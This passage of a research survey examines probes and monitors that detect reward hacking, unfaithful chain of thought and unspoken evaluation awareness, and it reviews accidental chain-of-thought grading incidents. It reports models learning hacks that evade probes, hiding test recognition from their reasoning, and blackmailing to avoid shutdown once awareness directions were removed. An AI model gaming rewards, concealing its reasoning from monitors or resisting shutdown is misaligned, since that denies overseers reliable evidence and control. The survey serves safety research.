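A probe with thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred training examples can separate those examples perfectly by chance. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, linear probes for whether a model acknowledges a cue had an AUC of 1.00 on their training data in every setting, but their average AUC on test data ranged from 0.64 to 0.89 across models and question sets. Even these averages are slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same test data.

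Angdembay and colleagues use a permutation test to allow for that choice. They shuffle the labels, refit the probe at every layer and record the best result, then repeat this many times. If none of 200 shuffles matches the real probe, the chance of getting a result this good without a real signal is at most about 1 in 200.

They also found that how well a probe works depends on how its training examples were produced. Telling a model to choose its answer first and then justify it is an easy way to produce unfaithful reasoning, but probes fitted on such examples did not work on the cases that people had labelled. For some models and data, probes did transfer when they were fitted on cases where a hint had changed the answer without being mentioned in the reasoning. To test for special-casing, the developer should therefore fit the probe on runs where the model special-cased without being told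 to.

### When training changes the activations

Even a probe that passes all these checks may fail later, because training changes the model's weights and so its activations. To separate this from a change in what the model writes, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, give the same text to the starting model and the trained one:

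drift = probe score in the trained model − probe score in the starting model

Suppose the same hacking response scores 0.80 on the probe in the starting model and 0.45 in the trained one. The text is identical, so the drift of −0.35 must come from a change in the activations. If the response scores low in both models, the trained model has instead learned a form of hacking that the probe never detected.

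A developer can calculate drift without labels, but drift does not measure the probe's current recall. To measure recall, someone has to sample runs from the penalised model at several points in training and label them by their actions. It also helps to fit a second probe on those runs. If the old probe fails and the new one succeeds, the activations still contain the information in a different form. If both fail on runs known to contain hacks, a low score from either is no evidence that the penalty removed the behaviour.

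Another option is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the starting model, whose activations cannot drift, as it reads all the text. But the copy receives only the prompt and what the penalised model wrote, so the probe can't detect a decision that exists only in the penalised model's own activations. For silent special-casing, the probe therefore loses much of its advantage over a text monitor.

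### Using a probe in the reward

Developers can also penalise a high probe score during training. This weakens the probe as evidence, because training can then lower the score by removing the hack, by producing a hack the probe does not detect, or by changing the model's activations.

Suppose a low probe score is 95% likely if the behaviour is gone and 10% likely if it continues. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, a low score raises the probability of removal from 50% to 90%. If training against the probe makes a low score 90% likely even when the behaviour continues, a low score raises the probability only to 51%.

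Wong and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on programming problems where the model could overwrite the function that ran the tests. They repeated each experiment ten times and used no chain of thought. With a penalty from a probe trained on other kinds of data, most runs still learned to hack. The models first used hacks that the probe already missed, and their activations changed only later. The average drift was −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe affected training only by lowering the reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning was enough to cause this.

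Their results also show that drift can occur while a penalty is working. They trained another probe on hacks from three earlier runs of the same task. It suppressed hacking in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones, but the drift in the seven new runs was −0.32. The probe's score in those seven runs therefore reflected both a real drop in hacking and a distorted measurement.

Weak penalties left the hacking in place, while stronger ones suppressed more of it but caused more drift. At the strongest setting, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Discarding flagged runs instead of penalising them prevented drift, but models could still hack in ways the probe missed.

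Jiang and colleagues had better results when they used their activation probe as a penalty. The share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 82–91% without the penalty to 1–5% with strong penalties. GPT-5.4 judged which solutions involved cheating, so the improvement does not depend on the probe's own scores. The probe also stayed accurate as the model changed over training runs of 120 to 360 steps.

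Weak penalties again failed to reduce cheating. A passing solution earned a reward of 1 and a failing one earned 0, so with a penalty of 0.5, a detected shortcut that passed still earned 0.5, more than an honest attempt that failed. After 120 training steps with that penalty, 81% of passing solutions used a shortcut, about the same share as without a penalty.

The better results may be partly due to the training data. This probe was trained on 133,009 labelled attempts at the same kind of task, whereas the probe that failed in Wong and colleagues' study was trained only on other tasks. Both studies used small models and shortcuts that were easy to verify.

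*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) used the frozen-copy approach in training to target padding, the reasoning that a model writes after it could already give the right answer. Runs received no reward if a probe on the frozen copy scored them as heavily padded. On a set of programming problems, the probe still separated padded from unpadded reasoning perfectly at the end of training. GPT-4.1, which never saw the probe's scores, rated 73% of the responses as faithful, compared with 49% for ordinary training. A frozen copy can detect padding because padding is visible in the text. The approach would probably not work as well for a hack that the reasoning never mentions.

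A developer who uses one probe in the reward can keep a second out of it, but the second may share the first one's weaknesses. Wong and colleagues found shared weaknesses among language-model judges. Training against one judge lowered its accuracy by 43% and that of three judges not used in training by 30–34%. The second probe should therefore be trained on different data and read different layers, and the developer still needs to check it against runs labelled according to what the model did.

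## Checking internal measurements against a known answer

To check a probe, a developer needs some runs where the right answer is known. The submitted code shows whether a model special-cased. But a model can recognise a test, or suspect a user's motives, without changing its answer. The usual evidence of such recognition or suspicion is a remark in the chain of thought, so a penalty that removes these remarks also removes the evidence needed to check the probe.

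Researchers have studied this problem most closely for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, and some newer models mention tests less often even though they are better at spotting them. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, point out that the other obvious ways to label whether a model recognised a test are unreliable too. Asking a model about an earlier conversation shows whether it can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it did so at the time. The source of a prompt doesn't show this either, because a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, and real users sometimes test a model's safeguards.

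### A marker for unspoken recognition

Donnelly and colleagues got around this by training Qwen3.5-27B to add a visible marker when it recognised a test. They first fine-tuned it on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional company whose "X100" models add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. The model learned to add the sign, but its reasoning also discussed whether it was being tested and whether to add the sign.

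The next stage removed discussion of tests and the marker from the model's reasoning. The researchers collected the model's answers to benchmark questions where the marker had appeared, and to real user conversations where it had not. Another model then edited this discussion out of the reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 5,000 of the edited runs, then on about 31,600 pairs in which the edited run was preferred. In half of the pairs, the rejected run also had the marker wrong, so the training discouraged the discussion while keeping the marker in place.

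This training deliberately makes the model mention possible tests less often in its reasoning, which a penalty may do by accident. Across 16 sets of prompts, the share of reasoning traces in which the model described the prompt as a test question fell from 10.1% in the original model to 3.4%. The share in which it suspected the user of testing it fell from 8.8% to 0.3%.

To check that the marker reflected recognition, they told the model in its instructions that it was, or was not, undergoing an evaluation. These are the shares of answers with the marker:

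| Prompts | Told nothing about evaluation | Told it is being evaluated | Told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks with tools) | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

One sentence in the instructions almost eliminated the marker on exam questions, so the marker is not just a response to the questions' format. But on tasks with tools, the marker was mostly missing even when the model had been told it was in an evaluation, so its absence there can't show whether the model recognised an evaluation.

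The statements in the instructions show that the marker depends on the idea of evaluation, but not that it appears when the model works out for itself that it is being evaluated. To test this, Donnelly and colleagues compared the marker with what the original model wrote about the same 3,176 prompts. The marker appeared on 72.4% of the prompts that the original model had described as test-like, and on 16.5% of the others. It appeared on only 10.6% of the prompts where the original model had suspected the user of testing it, compared with 23.7% of the others. The marker therefore tracks the thought "this looks like an exam question" fairly well, but it does not track the thought "this user wants to see whether I'll refuse".

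### Three detectors that had never seen the marker

They then tried to predict the marker from activations recorded before it appeared. They built every detector on the original Qwen model, so none used any information about what the marker meant. An auditor is in much the same position when examining a model that never mentions tests.

Four of the ten linear probes came from pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and the other six came from the original model's remarks about tests.

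Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens translates an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. It uses a matrix that records how a small change in the activation affects the model's final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts. Donnelly and colleagues compared the lens's scores for words such as "benchmark" and "graded" with its scores for words such as "customer" and "production".

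An activation oracle (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, *Activation Oracles*, 2025) is a copy of the model fine-tuned to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Here, the question was whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment.

All three worked best on activations from just before the model began its reasoning. The table gives the AUC of the best version of each, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. EvalAwareBench and Triggers are sets of mostly harmful requests with added hints that the model is being tested.

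| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

A median of 0.72 is too low to be much use for single runs. If the scores of marked and unmarked runs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only about 7% of the marked runs. The self-report probes that Jiang and colleagues tested on coding shortcuts caught more than 90% at the same false-alarm rate.

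Even these medians are inflated, because they come from the versions and positions that scored best on the test data. As a control, Donnelly and colleagues scored 12 neutral directions the same way. The 95th percentile of these had a median AUC of 0.69, higher than the best probe's. The good results on BBH are also doubtful, because a detector could do well by reacting to the prompt template. Those prompts begin with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the marker with an AUC of 0.97.

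The label may explain some of the failures. In EvalAwareBench and Triggers, the main hint of a test is the purpose of the request, but the marker does not track suspicion about purpose. A detector that correctly picked up this suspicion would be scored as wrong whenever the marker was missing.

Chance may also play a part. The researchers used one answer per prompt as the label, because the marker rate hardly changed over eight repeats. But a stable overall rate doesn't mean that the same prompts get the marker each time. On 200 EvalAwareBench prompts, the rate averaged 11.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points between repeats. If every prompt had the same 11.9% chance of the marker, the expected figure would be:

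√(0.119 × 0.881 / 200) ≈ 2.3 points

The figure would be zero if the same prompts got the marker every time. The observed figure is much closer to what chance would produce, although eight repeats give only a rough estimate. If chance decides many of these labels after the reasoning begins, no detector that uses earlier activations could predict them well. On BBH, the figure was 1.1 points, compared with 3.4 expected from chance, so those labels depend much more on the prompt.

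### Why other probes do better

In *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, probes kept high recall even after the models had learned to fool a monitor. That result is compatible with this one because those probes had an easier task. Researchers fitted them on runs from the setting where the probes would be used, with each run labelled by what the model did. Such probes can also detect hacking from incidental signs, such as the work involved in writing a hack.

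A probe built on the original Qwen model can work on the trained model only if both represent recognition in much the same way. Several rounds of fine-tuning may have changed that representation. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning changed probe scores for identical text. Six of the probes also learned from activations just before the original model remarked on a test. They may partly detect that such a remark is coming, and the trained model rarely makes one.

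The results do not show which of these explanations is right, or whether the activations contained the information at all. A probe fitted on the marker itself would help answer this. If it also failed, the information might be missing or too complicated for a linear probe. If it succeeded, it might have detected only that the model was about to print a section sign, which is a good reason to keep the detectors blind.

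A developer can refit a probe for special-casing on labelled code from the penalised model, but may have no labels for refitting a probe for the model's motive or its recognition that it is being tested.

The experiment has other limits. It used one model and one training recipe, and the training shortened the reasoning, from a median of 2,445 tokens to 486 on BBH (counting the answer). The marker is itself a kind of report, so the recognition is not fully hidden. That should have made the task easier than detecting recognition that never affects the output. The cues the model relied on were also conspicuous.

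### Earlier tests with known answers

Both newer methods had done better when the known answer was a fact about the whole model. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Their oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other method that read the models' internals. Recognition of a test varies from prompt to prompt, but each of these models has the same secret word in every conversation, so an auditor can question the oracle about many conversations and look for an answer that recurs.

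Oracles can also be right for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text. Given an activation from an exam question, it could infer that the prompt was an exam question and output "evaluation", whether or not the model had concluded that it was being evaluated. The paper also recommends giving the oracle activations from several layers and positions. Donnelly and colleagues used the original training recipe and a single activation, so newer oracles may do better.

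Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on a model known to reward hack. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens often ranked words such as "fake" and "secretly" highly at the start of the model's answer, and almost never did so for a clean baseline. But these words were already prominent before the reinforcement learning in which the model learned to hack, when it had only read synthetic documents about reward hacks. The words can therefore reveal that something is unusual about a model, but they don't measure how often it hacks.

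### Recognition that rarely reaches the text

Without a marker, researchers can still compare what a probe detects with what the model writes. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this with six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts about talking to a user or an evaluator, the same pairs used for one of the probes in the marker experiment. At its best layer, the probe separated WildChat conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7 in every model.

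The models rarely mentioned being tested when they answered the benchmark questions. A judge scored each output from 0 (no stated awareness of a test) to 3 (adapting to the test), and at least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0. The probe's score did little to predict which prompts would lead to such a mention. Its rank correlation with the judge's score stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it was no higher than the correlation for random directions.

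The correlation is weak partly because remarks were so rare. If a share p of outputs contains a remark, even a perfect probe, which ranks all of them above the rest, would have a rank correlation of only about √(3p(1 − p)). For Qwen3-32B, where 5.3% of outputs scored above 0, that maximum is about 0.39 when each output counts separately. The observed 0.19 is weak, but less so than it would be if the maximum were 1.

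It is also unclear how much recognition the probe detected. The AUC shows that the probe can separate benchmark questions from user conversations, but the two also differ in topic, style and length. The wording of the 16 pairs makes it less likely that the probe relies on such differences, but nobody knows which benchmark questions the models recognised as tests.

The comparison across training stages is more relevant to penalties. In Olmo3-32B, the share of outputs that stated some awareness of being tested rose from 3.8% to 6.1% between the last two stages of training. The probe's direction barely changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 (1 means identical). A model can therefore change how often it mentions tests with almost no change in the direction that separates tests from ordinary use. A fall in the mention rate after a penalty could be the same kind of change in reverse.

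### Changing the activations

A correlation between a probe's output and a behaviour doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

Heidari and colleagues added their probe's direction to the activations of four models while the models generated text. In three of them, this raised the average awareness score by 0.2 to 1.5 points at its peak. The fourth gave irregular results and often returned nothing. Adding the direction can therefore make a model talk about tests, even though the probe hardly predicts when a model will do so on its own.

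The marker experiment showed a similar contrast between probing and steering. The direction from the 16 pairs performed at chance as a probe just before the reasoning began, with a median AUC of 0.49. Yet pushing the activations along it raised the marker rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and pushing them the other way lowered the rate on WildChat from 14.8% to 0.9%. Changing a behaviour by pushing along a direction does not show that a probe can detect the corresponding state in a single run. A strong push can move a model into a state it seldom enters by itself, or affect the behaviour through a different mechanism.

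Interventions are more useful for finding out whether a hidden state affects behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a version of the blackmail scenario, in which an executive plans to shut the model down. They removed the lens directions for about 30 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The model then called the scenario a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Recognising the test had been restraining the model in some runs, although in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds after the directions were removed.

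They caution that a well-practised behaviour might bypass the representations that the lens reads. A hack rewarded throughout a long training run could be such a behaviour, so finding no sign of it with the lens would be weak evidence that a penalty had removed it.

### Separating awareness from refusal

Removing directions has its own weakness, because the same activations may serve several purposes. If a model becomes less aware of tests and also refuses fewer harmful requests, the loss of awareness may have caused the change in refusals, or the intervention may have affected both directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate awareness from refusal by changing individual neurons.

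Researchers compared each neuron's activity in sentences that mentioned a test with its activity in the other sentences of the same chains of thought. They then fixed the neurons that differed most at their average activity in those other sentences. Before this change, QwQ-32B and three OLMo 3 models mentioned a test in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs. Fixing 5,000 of about 1.8 million neurons reduced this to at most 1.4%. Changing random neurons in the same layers had little effect.

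QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests after the change. To see whether the missing remarks about being tested were the cause, Feng and colleagues looked at questions where the model made no such remarks with or without the intervention. On these questions, changing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while changing random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%. Since there were no remarks to remove, something else must have reduced the refusals.

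One candidate was a direct effect on refusal. In many models, a single direction in the activations has a strong influence on whether the model refuses. Let Δ be the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output, and r the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. They repeated the intervention with the part of Δ along r taken out:

adjusted change = Δ − (r · Δ) r

For example, if Δ is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the adjusted change is (0, 4). The model still stopped mentioning tests, but it recovered about half of the lost refusals. From this they estimated how much each route contributed to the fall:

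| Route | Share of the fall in refusals |
|---|---|
| Missing remarks about tests | 4–10% |
| Direct effect on the refusal direction | 48–57% |
| Less unspoken awareness, or other internal changes | 39–47% |

The first estimate is compatible with zero. The last estimate is an upper limit on the role of unspoken awareness, because it includes every other internal change that the method could not separate. It may also include some of the direct effect, if the refusal direction is incomplete.

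Changing the chosen neurons also lowered the score of a probe for evaluation awareness, but only part of that fall can be taken as support for a larger role for awareness. On prompts where the model had not yet started reasoning, changing the chosen neurons lowered the score by 1.98, while changing 30,000 random neurons lowered it by 1.07, more than half as much. Without the random control, the whole fall would have looked like a loss of awareness.

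The first row of the table matters most for penalties. In QwQ-32B, remarks about tests had little effect on refusals, so deleting them would probably change refusals very little. A penalty that only removed the remarks could leave a model that behaves just as differently in tests but shows less sign of it in its reasoning.

A developer could look for this by applying the adjusted intervention to the penalised model and its comparison model, with random neurons as a control for each. If the penalty removed the model's recognition of tests, the intervention should change the penalised model's behaviour less than the comparison model's. If it changes both equally, the recognition is probably still there. Nobody has tried this on a penalised model, and the developer would have to identify the neurons in the comparison model, because its reasoning still mentions tests. Those neurons might play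 a different role after the penalty, so a small effect would be harder to interpret than a large one.

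## Judging models that have already been released

Isolating a penalty's effect requires a comparison model, which rarely exists for a released model. Repeating a frontier training run is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it. They can compare a new model with its predecessor, but the two usually differ in data, training and style of reasoning, any of which could change how often the model mentions something. The developer has more evidence, including checkpoints from different points in training and records of what its graders read.

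### OpenAI's accidental grading

OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on its models' chains of thought. In 2026 it discovered that it had applied some by accident. During part of the reinforcement learning for several GPT-5 models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, the graders, which are language models whose scores feed into the reward, could read the reasoning of the model they were scoring. OpenAI found the mistake with a new system that scans training runs for this kind of error. It shared a draft of its findings with outside researchers, who assessed the evidence in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

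A grader that can read the reasoning may not penalise anything in it, so OpenAI compared the scores graders gave with and without the chain of thought. It found no easily measurable effect. The two sets of scores agreed about as often as scores from two graders that could not see the reasoning and had slightly different prompts.

This comparison could miss a small effect. Redwood's reviewer thinks changing the prompt might plausibly make graders disagree 3% of the time, which would hide another 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning. The reviewer would have preferred the average difference in reward across several prompts, divided by the standard deviation of the reward.

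A strong reaction to something rare might barely change even that average. Suppose scores run from 1 to 10, and seeing the reasoning moves them up or down at random with a standard deviation of 1 point. If it also lowers every score by 0.02 points, about 20,000 pairs of scores would usually be enough to detect this. If it instead lowers one score in a thousand by 5 points, the average falls by only 0.005 points, and detecting that would take about 300,000 pairs.

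OpenAI also tracked Guan and colleagues' monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and it stayed fairly constant. The company reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found the score unaffected. This rerun is the closest thing to a comparison model in the investigation.

Further experiments tested how much grading it takes to change a chain of thought. Various amounts of reinforcement learning failed to change properties of the reasoning such as how confident it sounded. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

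An example with invented probabilities shows how much a constant monitorability score can establish:

| What the grading did | Probability before the test | Chance of a constant score | Probability after a constant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing important | 80% | 95% | 93% |
| Made the reasoning much less revealing in general | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| Removed one rare, important kind of remark | 5% | 95% | 6% |

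The constant score nearly eliminates the second possibility. It leaves the third about as likely as before, because the score would probably have stayed constant in that case too.

### A rare thought in a small share of runs

Redwood Research's main objection concerns that third possibility. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose that in 0.1% of those runs, the model's reasoning mentions a misaligned goal of seeking power, and that the grader lowers the reward only when this happens. The share of all runs in which the thought costs the model some reward is:

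0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015, or 0.0015%

That is 15 runs in every million (1.5e-5, not the 1.5e-4 printed in the review). During training, the model learns to leave the thought out. Its reasoning is otherwise the same, so a monitor can still predict its actions in the monitorability tests, and the score does not change. The other 98.5% of runs don't reward the model for mentioning the goal, so they would not necessarily reverse what it learned.

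Whether 15 runs in a million are enough depends on how much training OpenAI did, which it keeps secret. The reviewer guesses the training might have involved ten trillion tokens. If reading the reasoning changed the score in 1% of the affected runs, up to 1.5 billion tokens would have been under pressure, or 150 million for the rarer thought.

The reviewer assumes that weak pressure on the reasoning adds up in proportion to its strength. If the reasoning accounts for a ten-thousandth of the spread in rewards, training on N runs should change it about as much as training on N/10,000 runs in which it accounts for all of the spread. On this assumption, 1.5e-4 of OpenAI's training could still exceed all the training in almost any published experiment on how fast reinforcement learning damages monitorability. The corrected product is ten times smaller, so the comparison is less secure for the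 rare thought than the reviewer suggests.

OpenAI's experiments on the amount of grading address part of this concern, and the reviewer finds them compelling for the properties they measured. But training may change some properties of the reasoning much faster than others. For example, a model might stop admitting to an unusual goal long before it starts to sound more confident.

The reviewer also notes that OpenAI may already know this scenario did not occur, because its staff or monitors may have read enough transcripts to notice such a thought. If the thought appeared in 0.1% of runs before the grading, 10,000 of those runs should contain about ten examples. If the rate had not changed, the chance of finding none in 10,000 later runs would be less than 1 in 20,000. Such a search could show that the thought had disappeared, but not whether the grading or some other part of training had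 removed it.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an earlier article on similar mistakes at another company, suggests altering the chain of thought in random runs, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the reward changes. A developer could use this method to test the grader directly, by inserting a sentence about seeking power into the chain of thought in a few hundred ordinary runs. If the grader takes 5 points off each time, the effect will be obvious even if the model rarely writes such a sentence itself.

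Losing the remark would mainly mean losing evidence that the model was misaligned. It would not necessarily make the model's actions harder to monitor, and the reviewer expects that if such a model tried to do damage, its reasoning would probably still reveal the attempt. But a model with a hidden goal might misbehave in subtle ways without writing about it, and pass the goal on to later models that train on its outputs. The reviewer puts the chance that the grading suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly concerning at perhaps 3%.

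Overall, the reviewer says that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the concern that the accidental grading would otherwise have added about deploying these models. For example, if news of the grading had raised someone's estimate of a risk from 1% to 2%, the evidence would bring it down to 1.2%.

That verdict depends on how far one trusts OpenAI. The reviewer gave the company no credit for claims it made without sharing its evidence. Someone who assumes the missing evidence is favourable would find the case stronger, while someone who suspects OpenAI of publishing selectively to reassure people would not find it convincing at all. The company did add answers to the reviewer's most important questions after reading a first version of the review.

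### Anthropic's exposed reasoning

Anthropic had already reported a larger exposure in its alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Redwood Research's account of the update, a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

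Similar incidents had happened before. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples to graders, mostly near the end of training, where those samples may have had a disproportionate influence. Claude Opus 4's graders could also see its reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this.

These percentages show how often training could have put pressure on the reasoning, but not how strong that pressure was. A reward function that is given the reasoning in 8% of episodes but doesn't use it does less harm than one that depends strongly on it in 0.01%. We therefore can't rank Anthropic's 8% against OpenAI's 1.5% without knowing how the reasoning affected each grader's scores.

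Redwood's article argues that Anthropic could have found the larger error cheaply, by having someone inspect exactly what the reward function received in 100 random samples. If a share p of samples is affected, the chance that at least one of 100 shows the error is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰:

| Share of samples exposed | Chance that 100 random samples reveal it |
|---|---|
| 8% | More than 99.9% |
| 1.5% | 78% |
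| 0.01% | 1% |

A manual check of that size would almost certainly have found the 8% error but missed the 0.01% one. Finding rare errors requires an automated search, such as the one OpenAI built, or a targeted look at the end of training.

Comparing tasks where the larger error occurred with tasks where it didn't may be a way to study its effect without retraining. The error was limited to computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments, according to a passage, apparently from Anthropic, quoted in a comment on the article. If so, ordinary programming was not exposed. Suppose an older model mentions a certain shortcut in 60% of cases on both office and programming tasks, and the exposed model does so in 30% of cases on office tasks and 50% on programming tasks. Mentions fell by 30 points where the reward function had access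 to the reasoning and by 10 where it didn't, so the exposure might account for the 20-point difference.

However, an equal fall in both places would not rule out the exposure as the cause. In Mitrani and colleagues' experiments, models also stopped mentioning the behaviour in their reasoning on tasks where the penalty was never applied, and the same could have happened here.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that these accidents are not the main reason Claude models put less of their reasoning into their chains of thought than OpenAI's models do. He suspects that Claude does not distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its answers, so training on the answers shapes both. This is the parametric spillover that Drori and colleagues described. He also suspects that the examples used to start off Claude's reasoning may include some that omit thinking the model has evidently done.

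The same article praised OpenAI for apparently not training against the chain of thought. Part of the evidence was that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to write about their intent to misbehave. OpenAI later found that it too had accidentally graded the chain of thought in some cases. Openly stated intent in some transcripts was therefore weak evidence that graders had never read the model's reasoning.

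### Recognising tests more often and mentioning them less

Opus 4.6 is also the model with the most suggestive change in what it mentions. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute compared it with its predecessor, Opus 4.5:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a test when asked | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned it unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The newer model recognised tests more than three times as often as the older one when asked, but brought them up about a fifth as often. If it had simply become worse at recognising tests, both figures should have fallen.

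Dividing the second row by the first would give a mention rate of 88% for Opus 4.5 and 5% for Opus 4.6. The 5% is too low if Opus 4.6 recognised some of the tests only when asked, and not while working. Unprompted mentions did fall in these tests, but it is unknown how much of the fall came from the model not mentioning tests it had noticed.

No source shows that the exposure of Opus 4.6's reasoning caused the fall in mentions of tests. Opus 4.5 is not among the incidents that Redwood lists, but the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the exposure. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes a new mode in which the model adjusts the amount of reasoning to suit the task, and a model that writes less has fewer chances to mention a test. Spillover from training on its answers could also have reduced the mentions. To show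 that the exposure was the cause, Anthropic would need to train Opus 4.6 again without it, or at least show that mentions fell most when the exposure occurred during training.

Besides examining what Opus 4.6 wrote, Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness and repeated several kinds of test, including its automated behavioural audits and its evaluations of deception. It also estimated how often the model was aware of a test without saying so. Such estimates are difficult to check because, as Donnelly and colleagues' marker experiment showed, it is hard to check a detector when the model says nothing.

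In OpenAI's newest models, by contrast, expressed awareness of being evaluated has increased. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by Apollo Research in which Astra's reasoning expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that, because awareness was so common and testing time so limited, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

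These figures do not measure unspoken awareness. A similar limit applies to the card's measure of "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI revised that part of the card after publication to stress that the measure counts only what the model writes.

### Why GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less

Astra often mentions tests, but OpenAI found that its chain of thought contains less incriminating information than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model can therefore become more open about one subject and less open about another, so how often it mentions tests is weak evidence of whether it would mention a hack.

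Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra more often wrote an empty or nearly empty chain of thought, or left out the evidence that a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared long chains of similar length, the gap mostly closed on impossible coding tasks and on two of the other evaluations. A simple example shows how length can produce such a gap. Suppose both models reveal a hack in 90% of long chains and 40% of short ones, but Sol writes a long chain 80% of the time and Astra 40%:

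Sol: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

Astra: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%

Here, neither model is more likely than the other to leave a hack out of its reasoning when their chains are the same length. Matching by length helps explain the difference between the models, but a monitor in deployment has to read the chains each model actually writes, and it would still miss twice as many of Astra's hacks as the other model's.

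On two evaluations, Astra revealed less even in long chains of reasoning. In one, which adds a patient's opinion to a health question, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the model's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. However, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. A developer who read only the reasoning would think the model had become more likely to hide this influence, and would miss that part of the disclosure had moved to the answer.

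Wording also contributed to the gap. In short chains of reasoning on impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more plainly described getting around a constraint. OpenAI does not treat this as proof of deliberate concealment, and most of the gap in these cases came from how the monitor separated suspicious from innocent reasoning.

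In some cases, a higher score did not mean a more open model. Astra scored higher than Sol when monitors saw only actions, but in one evaluation this was because it hid a leak of confidential figures less skilfully. Some of its other gains came from monitors flagging innocent runs by Sol. OpenAI found these explanations by reading the trajectories. The scores alone would have suggested an improvement.

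The decline makes some of Astra's good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitor relied partly on the reasoning, some of that drop could be because Astra mentioned its misbehaviour less often. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's. Half as many flags would then mean that Astra misbehaved about two-thirds as often as Sol (0.5 × 80 / 60 ≈ 0.67), rather than half as often. OpenAI expects that the actions alone would be enough to flag many severe kinds of misbehaviour, so missing mentions should distort those counts less. It is more worried about subtler kinds, such as sandbagging.

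OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training included no significant direct grading of the chain of thought, so a penalty on the reasoning probably does not explain the decline.

### How far models can shape their reasoning on request

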